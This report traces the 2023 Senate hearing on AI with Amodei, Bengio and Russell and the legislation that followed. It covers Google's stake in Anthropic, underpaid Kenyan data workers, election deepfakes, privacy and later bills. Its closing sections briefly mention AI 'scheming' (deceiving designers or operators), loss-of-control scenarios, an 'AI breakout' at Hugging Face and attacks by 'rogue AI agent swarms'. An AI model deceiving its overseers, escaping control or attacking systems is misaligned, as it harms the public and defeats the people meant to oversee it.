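### Hawley and Google's stake in Anthropic

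In his opening statement, Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities and did not mention extinction. His idea of a dystopia was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI. He used his first round of questions to ask Amodei who owned Anthropic.

Amodei said Google had invested in Anthropic but had no board seats, and guessed that its stake was in the "low double digits". Hawley cited press reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least 10%, which Amodei said sounded broadly correct. Hawley also noted that Microsoft reportedly owned almost 49% of OpenAI. When he asked why nobody had announced Google's investment at the time, Amodei said he could not speak for Google. He said the relationship was mainly about hardware, because Anthropic needed chips and the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

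Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening "at the present time" but did not rule it out. Hawley worried that a search company with a persuasive model and detailed information about its users could hold their attention and influence their votes. He asked whether Anthropic told Claude not to help massive companies make a profit. Amodei answered by describing Constitutional AI, and Hawley replied that what counts as ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology.

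Hawley had the stronger argument in this exchange. The developer writes the principles for Constitutional AI, and Hawley was asking who should have that power. If the method worked perfectly, a model's owner would have more control over the model, so progress on alignment could worsen the problem he raised. Bengio's written proposal for licensed organisations with a duty to serve the public would have been a more relevant answer, but nobody mentioned it.

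Amodei was right that Google had little formal control. In March 2025 *The New York Times* reported, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights or board seats. But a company that depends on an investor for money and computing power may still have reasons to please it.

### The question Amodei expected

No senator asked Amodei why anyone who thinks AI so dangerous would build it, which he called "one obvious question" in his written testimony. He gave three reasons there, but only the first in his opening statement, where he said that he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe that the benefits could outweigh the risks. His written examples of benefits included faster progress on cancer treatments, cheaper energy and more efficient government.

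Hawley's questions most directly challenge Amodei's third reason, that a company has to work at the frontier to develop the best defences. Frontier work requires a great many chips, and a company needs large investors to pay for them, so the more seriously Anthropic takes this argument, the more it needs companies like Google. Amodei also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would copy Anthropic's safety methods. They may, but each strong new model also gives them a reason to release their own sooner, and a senator could usefully have asked which effect was larger.

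### Kenyan workers and payment for data

Hawley entered a *Wall Street Journal* article into the record about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Contractors said the work had traumatised them. Hawley read out their average pay, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, and said OpenAI claimed it had thought they were getting more than $12. He asked how common such "disgusting, immoral labor exploitation" was in the industry.

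Amodei did not answer for other companies. He said Constitutional AI substantially reduced the need for this kind of work. He believed about 75% or more of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada and that all of them earned more than California's minimum wage, but said he would have to check the numbers. That minimum was $15.50 an hour in 2023, more than four times the highest figure Hawley had read out.

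Hawley's two complaints need different remedies. Better pay and counselling would help the Kenyan workers but would not bring jobs to America. Moving the work to the United States would take away the Kenyans' income and give Americans the job of reading descriptions of sexual abuse. Amodei's method spares people from reading some of the material, but it also eliminates some of the jobs. The workers were helping to make ChatGPT safer for everyone else. The witnesses wanted more of this safety training, but none of them had mentioned the harm to the people doing the work.

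Near the end, Hawley asked whether Americans should own their personal data and be paid when AI companies use it. Bengio said it would not always be possible to trace an answer to a particular piece of data, because a model combines information from many sources. He supported payment when an output was close enough to a copyrighted work, and wanted another way to share money with people who lose out, such as artists.

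Payment would do little for most people. If a company with $1 billion in annual revenue shared a tenth of it equally among 330 million Americans, each would get about 30 cents. A right to refuse would be more valuable. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

### Election fakes and cloned voices

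The senators asked about elections first because the next presidential vote was 15 months away. Russell was most worried about disinformation tailored to individuals. He said someone could give a model everything a voter had published, ask it for a campaign to persuade that voter, and then repeat this for "a million people before lunch". The witnesses made more specific proposals on elections than on almost any other subject.

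| Proposal | Witness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks added by developers, plus a legal duty to label AI content | Amodei | People can use open models that add no watermark, and deceivers will not label their fakes |
| A big red frame around machine-generated images | Russell | Platforms have to recognise the images first |
| Social media accounts only for people who have proved who they are, ideally in person | Bengio | It exposes dissidents and whistleblowers, and a real person can still post a fake |
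| Penalties for counterfeiting people at least as severe as for counterfeiting money | Bengio | Many offenders are abroad or hard to identify |
| Licences and standards for fact-checking organisations | Russell | Governments could use them against critics |

Amodei distinguished watermarks from labels, the first two measures in the table's top row. A watermark is a signal that a developer hides in a file so that software can detect it. A label is a visible notice that has to appear wherever the content ends up. He thought companies should work on watermarks and Congress on labels.

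Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for federal elections, did not think labels were enough, because viewers might see a fake Biden or Trump and miss a small mark at the end. Russell compared clear labels to the rules requiring credit card companies to print their interest rates prominently. Klobuchar replied that a credit card was nothing like a false report of a nuclear explosion. Her objection was sound, because regulators can punish a card company, which is a known business, but the maker of a fake may be anonymous.

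Klobuchar also pointed out that a fake might circulate without being an advertisement. Bengio replied that many countries ban advertising for a period before an election, and that such a ban would cover spreading these videos. Russell insisted twice that he did not want a "Ministry of Truth". He compared fact-checking standards to the courts, which he said have rules for finding the truth but do not say what it is. But courts do decide what happened in the cases before them, which is the power critics would fear.

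Klobuchar also asked about criminals who clone a granddaughter's voice and call her grandmother for money. Amodei pointed out that this was already illegal and said he would support stronger protections. Existing law was tested six months later, in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a fake Biden voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices covered AI, and it later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The authorities could therefore use existing law against someone they had identified, but doing so is much harder with a fraudster overseas.

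Congress has acted on one related harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Klobuchar sponsored with the Republican Ted Cruz, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Blumenthal had raised the problem in July 2023, but it was already well known.

### Blackburn on privacy and music

Blackburn told Amodei that good intentions did not reassure her. She had spent nearly four years working with Blumenthal on the harm social media did to children, which the companies had not intended either. She asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

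Russell wanted the law to require a company to tell users if it collects their conversations for training. He guessed that people who were told this would immediately stop using the system. He also proposed that chatbots and browsers formally guarantee to be "oblivious", meaning they would forget everything a user had told them.

Russell's guess has not held up well. OpenAI continued to train on consumer conversations unless users opted out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025, yet both companies' chatbots kept gaining users. Russell may have meant a much blunter warning than a setting or a change in terms. But many people seem willing to give up some privacy for a useful chatbot, so the guarantee is a better idea than disclosure alone.

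Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, the home of country music, described how the singer Martina McBride had tried to build a country playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. She then asked how musicians could make a living if AI imitated their songs. Spotify's software was choosing among existing recordings, much like the social media feeds that worried Russell, while a system that generates songs competes with musicians. Paying artists for training data might help with that competition, but it would not change which songs Spotify recommends.

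Russell said that copyright law was not ready for AI but that he was no expert, and he recommended a colleague, Pamela Samuelson, for a future hearing. Copyright does not protect the sound of a person's voice, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in March 2024, does. Blackburn and Klobuchar have co-sponsored a federal bill with a similar aim.

### A panel without a sceptic

All three witnesses had signed the extinction statement, so none was likely to dispute that catastrophe was plausible. Axios had noted that morning that *The New York Times* called Anthropic the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism". A sceptic might have asked Amodei how a chatbot's answers could lead to a working weapon, or questioned Blumenthal's claim that everyone agreed about superhuman AI. The witnesses could correct a senator's exaggeration, as Bengio did, but they had less reason to challenge each other's arguments.

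The panel was also poorly matched to the questions. Russell had to defer on copyright, and Amodei left the details of a law on scams to Congress. An election lawyer or a labour economist could have told Klobuchar and Hawley more. The subcommittee later chose more varied witnesses, hearing from a law professor and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft in September 2023. Its witnesses in September 2024 included Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher known for her work on the present harms of AI (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

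Mitchell and three co-authors, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had published the main version of that criticism in March 2023, in reply to the letter asking for a pause. They argued that talk of powerful future AI distracted people from harms already happening: exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn raised similar subjects, so the senators did ask about present harms, though concern about distant risks largely determined who testified.

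The catastrophic risks also dominated news coverage of the hearing. Fox News's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023) led with biological weapons, as did The Washington Times (2023). Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with weapons of mass destruction and a warning that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. It attributed both points to Amodei, although the second was closer to what Bengio had said. These stories gave little indication of how much of the questioning was about other topics.

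*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, lists supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, but mentions neither extinction nor biological weapons.

People who worked on catastrophic risk were pleased. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised both senators and witnesses for a "substantive discussion of existential risks". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says its writer had planned to collect a handful of quotations and was surprised to find so many. The number of quotations is compatible with the count of questions, since most of the relevant material came from the witnesses' statements and answers and from Blumenthal's own remarks.

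Other critics argue that fear of extinction benefits the largest companies, because it can lead to licences that small competitors cannot afford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, is among the best known of these critics. Their argument is somewhat plausible for a chief executive, but much less so for the two professors, who had no model to sell. Hawley, who was even less likely to side with large technology companies, soon endorsed licensing too.

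### The September framework

On 8 September, 45 days after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page outline for a law. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called it a "milestone" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Blumenthal's office published the text, which includes much of what the July witnesses had wanted, though Blumenthal had listed most of it in his opening statement before they spoke.

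| Part of the framework | In Blumenthal's July opening? | Support from the July witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced or high-risk AI, from an independent body | Yes | Bengio and Russell |
| Testing before deployment, and audits | Yes | All three |
| Watermarks, disclosure and data for researchers | Yes | All three, in part |
| Lawsuits against AI companies | Yes, through a bill already introduced | All three nodded |
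| Export controls on models and hardware | No | Amodei |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | All three, when Blumenthal asked |

He had read the written testimony by then, so his list could reflect some of it. But he said he was building on earlier hearings, and Russell said the committee had already discussed testing, licensing and a national agency. The last two rows are the most likely signs of the witnesses' influence, but they are weak signs because the United States already controlled chip exports and Blumenthal brought up incident reports himself. The witnesses probably gave the senators more confidence in a plan they already had.

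The senators' framework does not mention biological weapons, loss of control, compulsory recall, secure laboratories or a treaty. It does require "safety brakes", a term Blumenthal had used in July for a way to shut a system down, but in the framework the term means telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. These measures could help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop a system from copying itself.

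Blumenthal also presented the plan differently in Connecticut, where he told viewers about impersonations and fraudulent photographs, according to News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023). The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* nevertheless supported the licences and liability rules "wholeheartedly", presumably because a licensing body could later add tests for catastrophic risks. The framework never became law.

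### The "doomsday" forum

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the subject among the forums Schumer had promised in June, before the July hearing. Schumer (2023) explained in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the first hour was for risks and the second for solutions.

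The participants in the AI Insight Forum disagreed much more than the July witnesses had. Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Ng called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Kaplan represented Anthropic (*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Axios also lists a venture capitalist and a trade union official (*Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week*, 2023).

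Omaar (2023), representing a technology policy think tank, argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that people often claim a new technology has gone beyond human control, and that lawmakers should stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". A history of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence but a weaker reason to dismiss a particular warning, especially since past fear of nuclear weapons was well founded and led governments to take precautions.

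Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many experts who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he suggested that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer if leading companies changed how they built their models, a case nobody had made in July. The forum was closed to the public, who could read the written statements but not follow the debate. In May 2024, Schumer's group published a policy roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for AI research and left most of the regulation to other committees.

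### From fake photographs to rogue agents

In 2025 the two senators proposed legislation that addresses loss of control. Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) with Blumenthal on 29 September. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the programme would collect data on the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". The bill also defines "scheming behavior", which covers an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who design or operate it.

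The bill's language is much closer to Bengio and Russell's testimony than the 2023 framework was. But nobody used the word "scheming" at the July hearing. It became common later, as researchers began to report deception in tests, so the bill's language probably draws more on that work than on the testimony. Hawley also kept his older concerns. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, gives civil liberties and labour protections as much prominence as national security.

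In June 2026 Hawley published an essay in *The Free Press* titled "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It". In a passage quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), he wrote that AI is "a tool that can be used for good or for ill", and that the country could not leave decisions about it to investors and engineers in Palo Alto. He had made the same argument to Amodei three years earlier.

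Hawley paid more attention to AI systems after the break-in at Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. The same month, he and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Solender also connects the new interest in Congress to public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The July 2023 testimony may have prepared both senators to take these warnings seriously, but nothing in the letter shows that it did.

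Hawley asked in 2023 whether the leaders of both parties would be willing to act. The day before Solender's article appeared, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before the November elections.
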